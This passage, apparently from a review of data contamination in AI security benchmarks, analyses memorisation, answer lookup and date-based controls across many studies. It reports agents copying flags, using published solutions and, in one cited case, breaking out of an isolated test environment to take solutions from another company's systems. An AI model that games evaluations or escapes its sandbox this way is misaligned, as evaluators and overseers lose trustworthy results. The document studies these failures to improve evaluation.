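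Successes rose from 68 to 130 in 540 combinations of model and puzzle. The logs contained 71 attempts at cheating. In 63 of these the agent copied the flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a published solution. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag. If most of the 71 attempts succeeded on puzzles that the agent would otherwise have failed, they could explain the whole gain.

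To look for recall, Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests in 2025, where the puzzles were new and had no published solutions. Across three models and two agent programs, the average success rate was 6.3% in the live contests and 14.4% on the reused puzzles. The researchers call this evidence suggestive, and the new puzzles may have been harder. Ratings from a site that tracks these contests suggest similar difficulty, but they apply to whole events, not single puzzles.

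The researchers also told the agent not to use any knowledge of the puzzle from its training. With two of the models, successes on the reused puzzles fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, so 14 of the successes may have depended on recall. But the instruction may also have kept the models from using general security knowledge, which the researchers had meant to allow.

Puzzles are only indirect evidence about CVE tasks. A puzzle's answer is one short string, so an agent that finds or remembers it has solved the puzzle. In most CVE tasks, the public record supplies only part of the answer, and the agent still has to build an input that works on the program. Patching tasks are the most similar to puzzles, because the complete answer is public. The models in the CTFusion study, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also old. Newer models can solve many more puzzles without recalling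 or looking up the answers, but they are also better at finding answers online.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) found far less copying in their study of newer models, *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* They reconstructed 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 puzzles. For each of the 1,056 flags the agents obtained, they found where it first appeared in the log and used AI judges to decide whether the agent had attacked the target before that. Human experts settled the cases in which the flag had first appeared in the model's reasoning.

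Agents obtained 72.9% of the flags by executing an attack and 10.9% by reasoning alone. The remaining 16.2% had no adequate support. In 151 of these unsupported cases, the puzzle exposed the flag to the agent, and only 17 involved recall or outside lookup.

In two of those 17, the agent used a known answer after failing to reach the target. DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was meant to examine, wrote that the puzzle was "well-known" and gave the flag. Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the server it was meant to attack, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from it.

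The 17 cases are a minimum, because Milner and colleagues checked whether the agent had carried out an attack, not where it had got the idea. An agent that remembered a published solution and followed it step by step would count as having solved the puzzle properly. There is also no quick way to find the unsupported answers. A keyword check on the command that first revealed the flag marked 29.0% of them as suspicious, but it also marked 28.2% of the flags that agents had obtained by a real attack.

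### Controls and their limits

Deleting the version history is the simplest precaution. For each task, Le and colleagues remove the project's history and start a new one that contains only the faulty version. They also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that several, including SEC-bench, leave the full history in place. If SEC-bench's history was there when PatchBench's researchers ran their comparison, some of the close matches they found may come from agents looking up the answer. However, deleting everything also removes the older history that a real developer would consult.

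Turning off an agent's search tool does not keep it off the web, since it can still download pages from the command line. The tester has to cut network access for the whole environment, and none of the 13 benchmarks enforces this. Some models try to look up the answer much more often than others. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had agents fill in missing code at the sites of known flaws, using projects from CyberGym. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to fetch the original source code in half of its runs, while the other four models did so in at most 3.5%. Every attempt failed because the researchers had disabled the network.

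Even an isolated environment may not prevent models from looking up answers. In July 2026, models taking the ExploitGym test broke out of their isolated environment and, according to OpenAI (2026), obtained test solutions from another company's systems.

Testers also read transcripts, usually with an AI model doing the first pass. This works well for detecting lookup, because the log records any command that fetches a page or opens a file. Recall is harder to detect because it requires no command and the model may not mention it. Sun and colleagues had two AI judges search for statements about remembering the original code. The judges found none in the messages of the Chinese model GLM 5.3, but they found such statements in its private reasoning in 64% of runs.

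The judges could not read the other four models' reasoning, and those models' messages mentioned remembering the code in at most 1% of runs. GLM 5.3's messages also rarely mentioned remembering the code, but its reasoning showed frequent attempts to recall it. The 64% figure includes uncertain and failed attempts, and Sun and colleagues did not check whether what the model remembered was correct.

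Using only recent vulnerabilities rules out recall if the model's training ended before anything about them became public, but it does not rule out lookup. CAISI notes that an agent can find a solution that is newer than the model. Le and colleagues report that search engines index bug reports and advisories within hours. The fix commit may have been public for longer. Tests on recent vulnerabilities therefore need the same isolation as tests on old ones.

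## Measured differences between exposed and unexposed vulnerabilities

To estimate how much contamination raises a benchmark score, researchers compare one model's scores on vulnerabilities it could have seen in training and on those it could not have. They then test whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. Copied comments and logged web requests can show that a model already had the answer to a particular task, but not how much such cases add to the score.

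Most of these studies split the vulnerabilities by date, counting those published before the model's knowledge cutoff as exposed and later ones as unexposed. Dozono and colleagues also used flaws from a private codebase. CyberGym found no clear gap between the two groups, Dozono and colleagues found one of about 20 points, and in two other studies models did better on some tasks when the flaws were unexposed.

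### What the comparison assumes

The gap in scores between old, exposed flaws and new, unexposed ones measures the effect of exposure only if the two groups are otherwise equally hard. Suppose a model trained on none of the flaws would reproduce 10% of the old ones and 14% of the new ones, because the new ones are simpler. If exposure adds four points to the score on the old flaws, both groups come out at 14% and the comparison shows no effect. If the new flaws are harder instead, a model will score higher on the old ones even if exposure gave it no advantage.

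Old and new vulnerabilities probably differ in difficulty. Fuzzers tend to find shallow bugs early in a project's life, leaving harder ones for later years, and benchmark builders often collect old and new flaws in separate rounds. Lee and colleagues found that their agents solved a far larger share of old hacking puzzles than of new ones. They call it "highly challenging" to separate contamination from difficulty, because they had few ways to judge how hard a single puzzle was.

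One partial remedy is to check that both groups contain similar kinds of flaw. Another is to run a second model whose training data ends after the newest flaw in the test was published. That training data could include both groups, so if the second model also does worse on the newer flaws, they are probably harder.

*JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in Java code, labels each flaw "risky" if its CVE predates a model's cutoff and "clean" otherwise. It reports one score for all flaws and another for the clean ones. The difference between these scores understates the gap between risky and clean flaws, by about half when the groups are the same size, because the full set includes the clean flaws.

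### CyberGym's before-and-after results

Wang and colleagues split CyberGym by disclosure date for the four of eleven models that had more than 50 post-cutoff flaws. The agents worked at the standard difficulty. The table gives the success rates and counts, the p-value from Fisher's exact test, and an approximate 95% interval for the gap, calculated from the counts.

| Model | Pre-cutoff | Post-cutoff | Gap (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
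|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −0.6 | −7.7 to +6.5 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | +4.1 | 0 to +8.2 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −0.2 | −5.4 to +5.0 | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −0.4 | −3.2 to +2.4 | 0.77 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true success rates were equal. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. Wang and colleagues ran Fisher's test, which suits small counts, and a standard test for comparing two proportions. All eight p-values exceed 0.1, and the team concludes that contamination has limited impact on CyberGym.

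The interval shows which gaps are compatible with the data. With success rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ flaws, the standard error of the gap is √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂), and the interval extends about two standard errors to either side. For GPT-4.1, the standard error is 2.1 points. Almost all of it comes from the smaller group, the new flaws, so adding a hundred of them would narrow the interval much more than adding a thousand old ones.

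GPT-4.1's interval starts almost exactly at zero, which makes the result look closer to significance than the p-value of 0.13 does. The simple formula for the interval is unreliable with only eight successes, and a method better suited to small counts gives roughly −1 to +7 points. Either way, the data are compatible both with no effect and with exposure accounting for most of GPT-4.1's 9.7% on older flaws.

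The split between older and newer flaws is the same for o4-mini as for GPT-4.1, so its results could in principle show whether the newer flaws are harder. Its success rate did not fall on the newer flaws, but it succeeded on only four of them. Wang and colleagues also found that it often stopped early to ask the user for confirmation, so its score partly reflects these early stops.

Without a description, GPT-4.1 succeeded on five of the same 142 flaws, which matches its overall rate of 3.5%. This result is no more decisive, because five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%.

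The two groups may also differ in difficulty because they come from different sources. Almost all of GPT-4.1's post-cutoff group comes from the 139 newer flaws that CyberGym's builders gathered, while the older flaws come from the ARVO collection. Both sets passed the same quality filters, which reduces this concern, but Wang and colleagues do not report checking whether the two groups match in input length, the feature most closely linked to success in their results.

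Wang and colleagues also argue that reproducing a flaw takes long chains of reasoning that nobody has published, and they cite the low success rates as support. Low scores rule out wholesale copying of reference inputs, but a fair share of a model's few successes could still have come from flaws described in its training data.

### What a non-significant gap leaves open

CyberGym may have too few post-cutoff flaws to reliably detect an effect of exposure. If exposure doubled a model's success rate, from 5% on post-cutoff flaws to 10% on pre-cutoff ones, a comparison with groups the size of GPT-4.1's would reach statistical significance only about half the time. Detecting that effect 80% of the time would require about 280 post-cutoff flaws, twice as many as CyberGym has.

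Showing that exposure makes no important difference requires a different test. The researchers would choose the largest gap they consider negligible, say two points, and show that the whole interval lies within it. None of CyberGym's four intervals would pass. Even for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose slightly better score on new flaws is the clearest apparent evidence against inflation, the interval allows a gap of 6.5 points, more than half of the model's score on old flaws. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, the study of memorised code in general programming tasks, likewise warns that "nonsignificance is not equivalence" when discussing its own null result.

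Combining the four models' results would add less information than four independent samples would, because their post-cutoff groups overlap heavily, with each model attempting mostly the same hundred or so flaws. If those flaws happen to be unusually easy, all four models will score higher.

The way a test's questions are written can also hide an effect. *Test of Time* (2025) found that scores on questions a language model had written from papers did not fall after the cutoff, even for papers that the researchers showed to be contaminated. Other ways of writing questions from the same material can produce a very different pattern over time.

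CyberGym's descriptions were also reworded by a language model, in this case from commit messages. The rewording may remove phrases that would have helped a model recognise the original fix, but the code and many of the function names remain. *Test of Time* concerns questions and answers rather than crashing programs, so it shows that a flat result is weak evidence of no effect but gives little indication of how large a hidden effect might be here.

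### Newer models

The models in CyberGym's comparison were weak by 2026 standards. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, although high reasoning effort nearly tripled its success rate on a subset of the tasks. A weak agent may gain little from remembering a patch. GPT-4.1 failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks even when it was given the patch, so remembering the patch would probably have helped it no more. A stronger agent might be able to use a partly remembered patch to produce an input that triggers the vulnerability.

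Newer models may also have memorised more. Claude Fable 5 reproduced 15.1% of *BOBA*'s code blocks and 14.5% of other code that the same projects had published before its cutoff, so it seems to have memorised the projects in general rather than the benchmark. However, a very capable model may solve most tasks without relying on memory, which would limit any gap between its results on exposed and unexposed vulnerabilities.

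Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of a stronger model in *Patch-to-PoC*. They built an agent called K-Repro and ran it on 100 Linux kernel flaws from Google's kernelCTF programme. The agent received the patch for each flaw and, without internet access, had to write a program that crashed the unpatched kernel. The researchers dated each flaw by its patch rather than its CVE entry, and both models they tested had a cutoff of 30 September 2024.

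GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at its highest reasoning setting, reproduced 34 of 58 pre-cutoff flaws (58.6%) and 22 of 42 post-cutoff flaws (52.4%), a difference with p = 0.55. For GPT-5.1 Codex at medium effort, the rates were 48.3% and 45.2% (p = 0.84). Pu and colleagues also compared the makeup of the two groups. Flaws that depend on the exact timing of parallel operations, the hardest for the agents, made up 24% of each group, and the shares of the main types of memory error were similar.

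The prompt contained the patch, so memorizing the patch gave no advantage. Any advantage from memorization had to come from published exploits and write-ups. KernelCTF publishes these for many of its flaws, so there should have been plenty to memorize for the older group. However, some of the write-ups were published after a delay and may have missed the cutoff.

The agents sometimes succeeded with the first program they tried, including on post-cutoff flaws, which accounted for three of the stronger model's six first-try successes and three of the other model's ten. A first-try success therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent already knew the answer.

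This is better evidence than CyberGym's that a capable agent can do about as well on flaws it has not seen. It is still an imprecise measure of inflation, because the 95% interval for the stronger model's gap runs from about −13 to +26 points. When Pu and colleagues repeated the run, the agent failed to reproduce 11 flaws that it had reproduced the first time, and reproduced 7 that it had not. The six-point gap is well within that kind of variation.

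Researchers can no longer make this comparison on many benchmarks. CyberGym's newest flaw dates from 21 April 2025, so the benchmark has no post-cutoff flaws for a model trained on later data. *CheckerBench* (2026), in which agents write programs that detect a given kind of flaw, has 300 tasks. Only three involve a CVE published after the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and for most of the models tested, no task involves a CVE published after the model's release.

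On the kernel benchmark in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the strongest agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 14 of 25 Linux tasks without a proof of concept. Splitting the benchmark by date would again leave too few new flaws to show whether earlier exposure had helped, because only four of its 40 CVEs have identifiers from 2025 and the rest are older.

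### Public and private Java code

Dozono and colleagues compared 100 public Java vulnerabilities, each from a different open-source project, with 35 from Teamscale, a commercial tool for checking code quality. Teamscale's source code is private, and its developer, CQSE, records security bugs internally, without CVE entries. Two of the researchers work for CQSE.

As in the zt-zip example, the five models had to name the methods that needed repair. A model scored a hit if any flaw it reported included a method that the fix modified. Each reported flaw with no such method counted as a false alarm. Statistical recall is the share of vulnerabilities that the model hit. Precision is the share of its reports that were hits, and the F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

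| Model | Precision, public | Precision, private | Recall, public | Recall, private | F1, public | F1, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.40 |

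Average precision fell from 56% on the public flaws to 34% on the private ones, and F1 was about 20 points lower. Every model did worse on the private code by all three measures. The fall in precision was significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, which showed no significant change on any measure.

Contamination could plausibly cause a gap this large. The task is close to ideal for recall, because the fix commit gives the answer and the prompt contains no description that would make remembering it unnecessary. The models may also have understood the public projects' code better because they had seen it many times, without remembering any particular fix.

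But the two sets also differ in several other ways. More than 30 people have worked on Teamscale over ten years, with code reviews and automated security checks. Those checks may have caught the obvious mistakes early, so the remaining flaws could be harder than average. File length also matters, because a long file gives a model more chances to report something that is not on the answer key.

The public and private sets also differ in their mix of flaws. Dozono and colleagues sorted the flaws into injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands or code into a program's input, and access-control flaws, which let someone reach data or functions that should be off limits. The public set has 54 injection and 46 access-control flaws, and the private set has 10 and 25.

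Average F1 was 27 points lower on private access-control flaws than on public ones, and 16 points lower for injection. GPT-4o did slightly better on the private injection flaws, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.63, though this rests on only ten flaws. Contamination alone does not obviously explain why the drop was so much larger for access control. The kinds of flaw may also have differed. All 46 public access-control flaws are path traversals like the one in zt-zip, a well-known pattern that models can learn to spot. The private ones were not labelled as precisely, and the class can include much less uniform mistakes, such as a missing permission check.

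All five models did worse on Teamscale, but this adds little to the case for contamination, because an unusually difficult codebase would also lower all their scores. The significance tests show that the models did worse on these 35 flaws than chance would explain, but they can't separate contamination from difficulty either, since all 35 flaws come from one product. Dozono and colleagues recognise this and call their work a case study. It is unknown how much of the shortfall comes from contamination, but a company that relied on the public scores would have expected far better results on Teamscale than the models delivered.

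### The date split in the Java study

Dozono and colleagues also divided the 100 public flaws by the year of their CVE record, into 81 from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onwards. They treat the newer group as mostly unseen, but the models' cutoffs range from October 2023 to October 2024, and only one of the 19 records dates from 2024. At least 18 of the newer flaws were public before the two Claude models' cutoffs. For the other three models, only the 2024 flaw and those from the last months of 2023 could have become public after the cutoff.

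F1 was lower on the newer flaws for every model. It fell by 26 points for o3-mini, 18 for GPT-4o, 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5 each for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three of the 15 tests gave p-values below 0.05: o3-mini's recall, o3-mini's F1 and GPT-4o's recall. With so many tests, one such result by chance would be unsurprising, and o3-mini's two are closely related because F1 is calculated partly from recall.

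Claude 3.7 Sonnet can serve as a rough control, because it could have seen nearly all the flaws in both groups. Its F1 fell only a little, which suggests that the newer flaws are only slightly harder. The much larger falls for o3-mini and GPT-4o, which have the earliest cutoff, would then be consistent with contamination. But Gemini 1.5 Pro's cutoff is only a month later, and its F1 fell no more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With 19 flaws, a few lucky or unlucky answers could produce the whole pattern.

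Models may also be less familiar with newer vulnerabilities, even those published before the training cutoff. A vulnerability from 2018 has had years to spread through advisories, tutorials and copied code, while one from mid-2023 has had a few months. A date split only separates exposed vulnerabilities from unexposed ones, but the number of copies in the training data probably matters as well.

### A comparison that reverses between stages

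*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) divided penetration testing, an authorised attack meant to reveal a system's weaknesses, into stages and tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 12 vulnerable systems. Scores on tasks involving pre-cutoff CVEs were not consistently higher across the stages than scores on all other tasks. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that exposure had only a limited effect.

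That summary obscures two patterns that held for all nine models. In the stage that collects possible weaknesses, the models scored 0.10 to 0.30 higher on the pre-cutoff flaws, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures the overlap between the model's list and the experts' list. In the stage that writes exploits, the share of exploits that worked was 29 to 75 percentage points lower for the pre-cutoff flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was zero for the pre-cutoff flaws and 75% for the rest.

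The makeup of the groups probably explains much of this. The "post-cutoff" group also includes 83 weaknesses that have no CVE, such as weak passwords and faulty settings. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the group has 96 entries, so only 13 are CVEs newer than its training data. The comparison is therefore largely between flaws with a CVE and flaws without one.

The models found only 17% of the weaknesses without CVEs. One system contained a zero-day with no public record, and every model missed it. Flaws with a CVE entry are easier to collect because the entries follow a standard format. In this stage, the models wrote search queries that a program ran on the live web, so they may have done better on flaws with CVEs because they could look them up, which the task allowed, rather than because they recalled them.

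The advantage reverses when models write exploits, perhaps because a weak password takes less skill to exploit than a complicated software bug. One CVE in the set needed an attack with twelve parameters, and GPT-4o supplied four. The prompt also gave every model the details of the weakness, so remembering the public record would have helped little. Neither pattern is strong evidence about contamination.

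### Better scores on newer vulnerabilities

Security teams have too many vulnerabilities to fix at once and must decide which are urgent. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, NDSS workshop, February 2026) tests how well three models make this decision for 384 vulnerabilities. Half were published before all three models' training cutoffs and half after all three. The paper leaves out vulnerabilities from the three months in which the cutoffs fell.

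GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash answered four questions about each vulnerability: whether attackers were already exploiting it, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it could do, and how much it would harm the organisation or people's wellbeing. The researchers took the correct answers to the first three questions from a database kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. They chose the answer to the fourth themselves and described a matching organisation in the prompt.

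Average F1 was 0.39 for the older vulnerabilities and 0.44 for the newer ones, the opposite of the expected effect of contamination. The p-value was 0.075, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.09. But the test compares 144 combinations of model, prompt style and question, all of which reuse the same vulnerabilities. It shows how much the result varies between prompts and models, but is much weaker evidence of whether another 384 vulnerabilities would give the same result.

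Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that exposure may have hurt the models' performance. The public account of a vulnerability changes as researchers publish exploits and vendors revise their advisories, so a model may have learned conflicting versions. For a new vulnerability, it has only the information in the prompt. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it, and the models' training data is secret.

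Errors in the answer key could have a similar effect. CISA's data lists no exploitation for CVE-2019-2861, but a public exploit archive holds at least a proof of concept for it. A model that correctly remembered the proof of concept would lose marks. The older and newer vulnerabilities may also differ in how many have known exploits, which would change F1 even if the model judged both groups equally well. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026), a review of this field, treats higher post-cutoff scores as evidence against simple memorisation and for differences in the records themselves.

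### How the task changes the gap

The studies differ in how directly a public record answers the task. In the Java study, the fix commit contains the complete answer. In CyberGym, the answer is an input that may never have appeared in any readable text. In the prioritisation study, the answer is CISA's judgment, which can differ from what a model learned from other public sources. Exposure should therefore help most in the Java study and least in the prioritisation study, and the results follow that order.

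A deliberate contamination experiment supports the idea that contamination especially inflates scores on tasks that require exact answers. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in Rust code, trained three models on every test item and then altered the code. Changes that preserved the program's meaning removed up to 71.2 points of inflation from the score for identifying the faulty lines, while the score for judging whether the code was vulnerable stayed high for some of the models. A model would normally get far less exposure to test items from the open web, so the size of the effect does not carry over to ordinary training, though the contrast between the two tasks probably does.

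In *CheckerBench*, agents must write a program that detects a kind of flaw, and the public record of a CVE rarely includes such a program. Renaming the identifiers in 100 tasks reduced how often Claude Opus 4.8 named the exact CVE from 10% to 1%, but its success rate on the tasks fell by only three points. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, recognition fell from 8% to 1% and success by two points. Recognising a flaw therefore gave the models little help in writing the detection program.

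CyberGym's prompts describe the flaw and K-Repro's contain the patch, so remembering the vulnerability helps an agent less. A small gap between exposed and unexposed vulnerabilities on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the gap on a test where the agent has to find a known flaw from the code alone.

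## Benchmarks limited to vulnerabilities published after training

Benchmark builders can avoid estimating the effect of exposure by testing a model only on flaws that became public after its training ended. These dates are hard to establish because developers state training cutoffs loosely and a CVE entry often appears later than the fix it describes. The benchmark also needs new flaws once a model with a later cutoff is released.

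### Selecting the flaws

The full procedure has five steps:

1. Establish the knowledge cutoff of every model in the test and take the latest one. If a developer gives only a month, use its last day.
2. For each candidate flaw, date every public trace: bug report, fix commit, regression test, advisory, CVE entry, proof of concept and exploit write-up.
3. Decide which of these traces reveal a decisive part of the answer, and keep the flaw only if the earliest of them is later than the cutoff.
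4. Block lookup with the network and version-history controls described earlier, since all these records are online by the time of the test.
5. Select again whenever a model with a later cutoff joins the comparison.

A flaw qualifies if min(t₁, …, tₖ) > max(c₁, …, cₘ), where the t's are the dates of the traces that reveal it and the c's are the models' training cutoffs. Using the latest cutoff excludes some flaws that would have been uncontaminated for models with earlier cutoffs, but it gives every model the same tasks.

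For a patching test, the date to compare with the training cutoff is usually that of the fix commit. For a finding test, the relevant date may be earlier, if a public bug report named the faulty function before anyone had written a fix. If the prompt already contains the patch, as in K-Repro, the builder could instead use the date of the first public proof of concept or exploit, but the fix date is still safer because the fix may include a regression test that triggers the flaw.

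### The gap between fix and disclosure

Selecting by CVE date is the easiest method, since every entry carries its publication date, but it lets in flaws whose fixes were already public. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, measured part of the delay between a fix and its CVE entry for 18 security fixes to the JavaScript engine of Mozilla's Firefox browser. The fixes appeared in Mozilla's public repository a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. The Anthropic researchers were interested in attackers, who can study a fix during those days, but anyone collecting training data can copy it just as easily.

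One of these fixes became public 18 days before the release of Firefox 148 on 24 February 2026, which puts it on 6 February. Suppose a builder wants to use the flaw to test three models with different cutoffs:

| Model's cutoff | Classified by release date | Classified by fix date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2026 | Post-cutoff | Post-cutoff |
| 15 February 2026 | Post-cutoff | Pre-cutoff |
| 28 February 2026 | Pre-cutoff | Pre-cutoff |

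The two rules give different results for the second model. Its developer could have collected the repaired code during the nine days before the cutoff, so the flaw is not safe to use, even though the release came later.

The longer the builder collects flaws, the smaller the exposed share of the benchmark. If fixes appear d days before their CVE entries, and the benchmark covers CVEs published in the T days after the cutoff, about d/T of the set is exposed, assuming a steady rate of disclosure. A 19-day lead would expose 8% of an eight-month set and 21% of a three-month set. A 90-day lead, as with the zt-zip flaw, would expose the entire three-month set.

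The 19-day figure is probably low for software in general, because Xiao and colleagues chose Firefox partly for how quickly Mozilla ships fixes. They also measured the time to release, and the CVE entry may come later.

Commit dates can mislead too, because a maintainer may write a fix during an embargo and publish it weeks later. This makes the flaw look older than it is, which at worst leads the builder to exclude a usable item. Flaws in closed-source software are easier to date. Microsoft normally posts its repaired Windows files and a short advisory on the same day, the second Tuesday of the month, so there is no earlier public commit to find.

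### What the cutoff date leaves out

A developer's stated cutoff usually describes the large body of text the model first trained on. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on tasks that a program can grade, and some of this material may be newer than the cutoff.

Training a model after its original cutoff can change its benchmark score considerably. In *CVE-Factory*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned more than 1,000 CVEs into practice tasks, recorded Claude Opus 4.5 working on them, and trained the open model Qwen3-32B on the recordings. Its success rate on LiveCVEBench, their benchmark of recent flaws, rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. Much of the gain is probably real skill, because the additional CVEs they sampled for training did not overlap with the test and the model also improved at general command-line work. But Qwen3-32B's original cutoff does not reflect what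 it learned from the newer model's output, and that cutoff would have been the same even if the practice tasks had included the test flaws.

A benchmark builder who distrusts a model's stated training cutoff can use only vulnerabilities published after the model's release. The developer can't have trained the model on these unless it later updated the model under the same name. This approach excludes every vulnerability disclosed between the cutoff and the release, often several months' worth.

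Copied fixes are harder to deal with because many projects reuse code from other projects or maintain several versions, so the same fix can appear more than once. *N-day Vulnerabilities*, a doctoral dissertation, found that some patches take months or more than a year to reach users, partly because maintainers do not know which versions a flaw affects. A late copy looks like a new fix, although a model may have trained on the original.

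Many CVE entries could lead a benchmark builder to date a flaw too late. The Linux kernel project gained the authority to issue CVEs in February 2024. It then assigned them to thousands of backported bug fixes (fixes copied from newer versions into older ones), according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026). To date such a flaw properly, a builder has to search related projects and branches for the first appearance of the changed lines, because the commit linked from the CVE entry may be only the latest copy.

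### How existing tests apply the rule

Existing tests of recent flaws follow looser versions of this procedure. One of them, which lies outside the CVE system, is the update of SCONE-bench by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. SCONE-bench tests attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can hold and pay out money automatically. The table compares the update with LiveCVEBench, Gatti Pinheiro's set of Python flaws, and the two halves of Anthropic's N-day study.

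| Test | Flaws | Task | Date rule | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCVEBench (Luo and colleagues) | 190 | Patching | CVE published May to December 2025, with results split at each model's release | Claude Opus 4.5: 42.3% |
| CVE-Bench (Gatti Pinheiro) | 20 | Patching | Flaws from late 2025 and early 2026, 16 of them disclosed after March 2026 | GPT-5.5: 50% of 60 runs |
| SCONE-bench update (Cheng and colleagues) | 12 | Finding and exploiting | Attack reported after 1 January 2026, the latest cutoff of any model tested | Claude Mythos Preview: all 12, with eight tries each |
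| Windows kernel (Xiao and colleagues) | 21 | Exploiting, given the patch | Flaws from January and February 2026, after every tested model's cutoff | Claude Mythos Preview: 18 crashes, 8 full exploits |
| Firefox (Xiao and colleagues) | 18 | Exploiting, given the patch | Fix public for at least 90 days, with no stated cutoff rule | Claude Mythos Preview: 14 crashes, 8 exploits |

LiveCVEBench is by far the largest. Its tasks cover 14 programming languages and 153 code repositories, and the prompt imitates a user's bug report instead of quoting the advisory. Luo and colleagues compared each model's results on CVEs published before and after the model's release. Every model did worse on the later ones except Claude Sonnet 4.5 running in an agent program called Terminus-2. The researchers consider the drop a possible sign of contamination and also evidence that the kinds of flaw are changing.

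Splitting vulnerabilities by a model's release date does not separate those it saw in training from those it didn't very well. Flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff but before its release go into the earlier group, although the model probably never saw them. Shi and colleagues put the cutoff of Claude Opus 4.5 at May 2025, so nearly all of LiveCVEBench, by CVE date, is post-cutoff for that model, including entries from before its release.

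After reading the transcripts, Luo and colleagues concluded that the models found the faulty code faster in the earlier projects because they knew those projects better, perhaps without remembering any patch. Qwen3-Coder made its first successful edit after an average of 6.4 steps for the earlier flaws and 10.3 for the later ones. GPT-5.1-Codex began editing by step 6 on one early flaw, but on a later one it spent 34 steps exploring and then ran out of time. The GPT-5.1-Codex comparison covers only two transcripts, and the later flaws may simply be harder to locate. If the explanation is right, though, limiting a benchmark to recent vulnerabilities would not remove the advantage, because a newly disclosed flaw in a famous project would still be easier for a model than an equally simple flaw in a project absent from its training data.

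In *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, Gatti Pinheiro selects vulnerabilities by disclosure date, so some fixes may predate the models' training cutoffs. He acknowledges this but argues that a model is unlikely to have seen the advisory, the faulty code and the fix together. However, seeing the fix alone is enough for a patching task. GPT-5.5 repaired 12 of the 20 flaws when given the full advisory, 8 when given only a description of what an attacker could do, and 10 when given the file and function name with a hint about the problem.

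The SCONE-bench update has a more reliable date rule, because attackers have no reason to announce a contract's flaw before stealing from it, and the theft is often the first public sign of the flaw. The agent also has to find the flaw unaided, and recall would help greatly with that if the attack were in the training data. Claude Mythos Preview's success on all 12 contracts is therefore good evidence of skill. The ranking of models is less reliable, because Cheng and colleagues score by the simulated money stolen, and one or two valuable contracts can decide the order. Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. Only one other model exploited the contract called truebit, and no other model exploited makina.

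In Anthropic's N-day study, Xiao and colleagues state that all 21 Windows flaws came after the tested models' cutoffs. They do not say this about the Firefox flaws, where the 90-day minimum favors older ones. Fifteen of the 18 Firefox fixes shipped in Firefox 148. The median gap between a fix reaching the public repository and shipping was 19 days, so most of the 15 probably reached the repository in late January or February 2026. That would place them after the same models' cutoffs, though a fix that took unusually long to ship could be an exception. As in K-Repro, the agent had the patch and no internet access, so only a published exploit or proof of concept could have helped it further.

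### How quickly a clean set expires

For a given model, the only clean items in a benchmark are flaws published after the model's training cutoff. CyberGym ends in April 2025, before Claude Opus 4.5's cutoff, so it has no clean items for that model. Shi and colleagues had to add flaws disclosed later to compare results before and after the cutoff on CyberGym-E2E.

Newer sets are expiring in the same way. The 190-task version of LiveCVEBench ends in December 2025, so it has no vulnerabilities published after the cutoff of a model trained on data up to 1 January 2026. Luo and colleagues promise continuous updates, and the benchmark's value as a contamination control depends on those updates. The Windows set ends in February 2026, so any model with a cutoff in March or later could have trained on all of it.

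Benchmark sets expire even sooner under the stricter release-date rule. The Windows set would have failed this rule for Claude Mythos Preview from the start, because Anthropic announced that model on 7 April 2026. A builder who follows the rule has to collect new vulnerabilities after each model release and test the model before its successor replaces it.

### The costs of renewal

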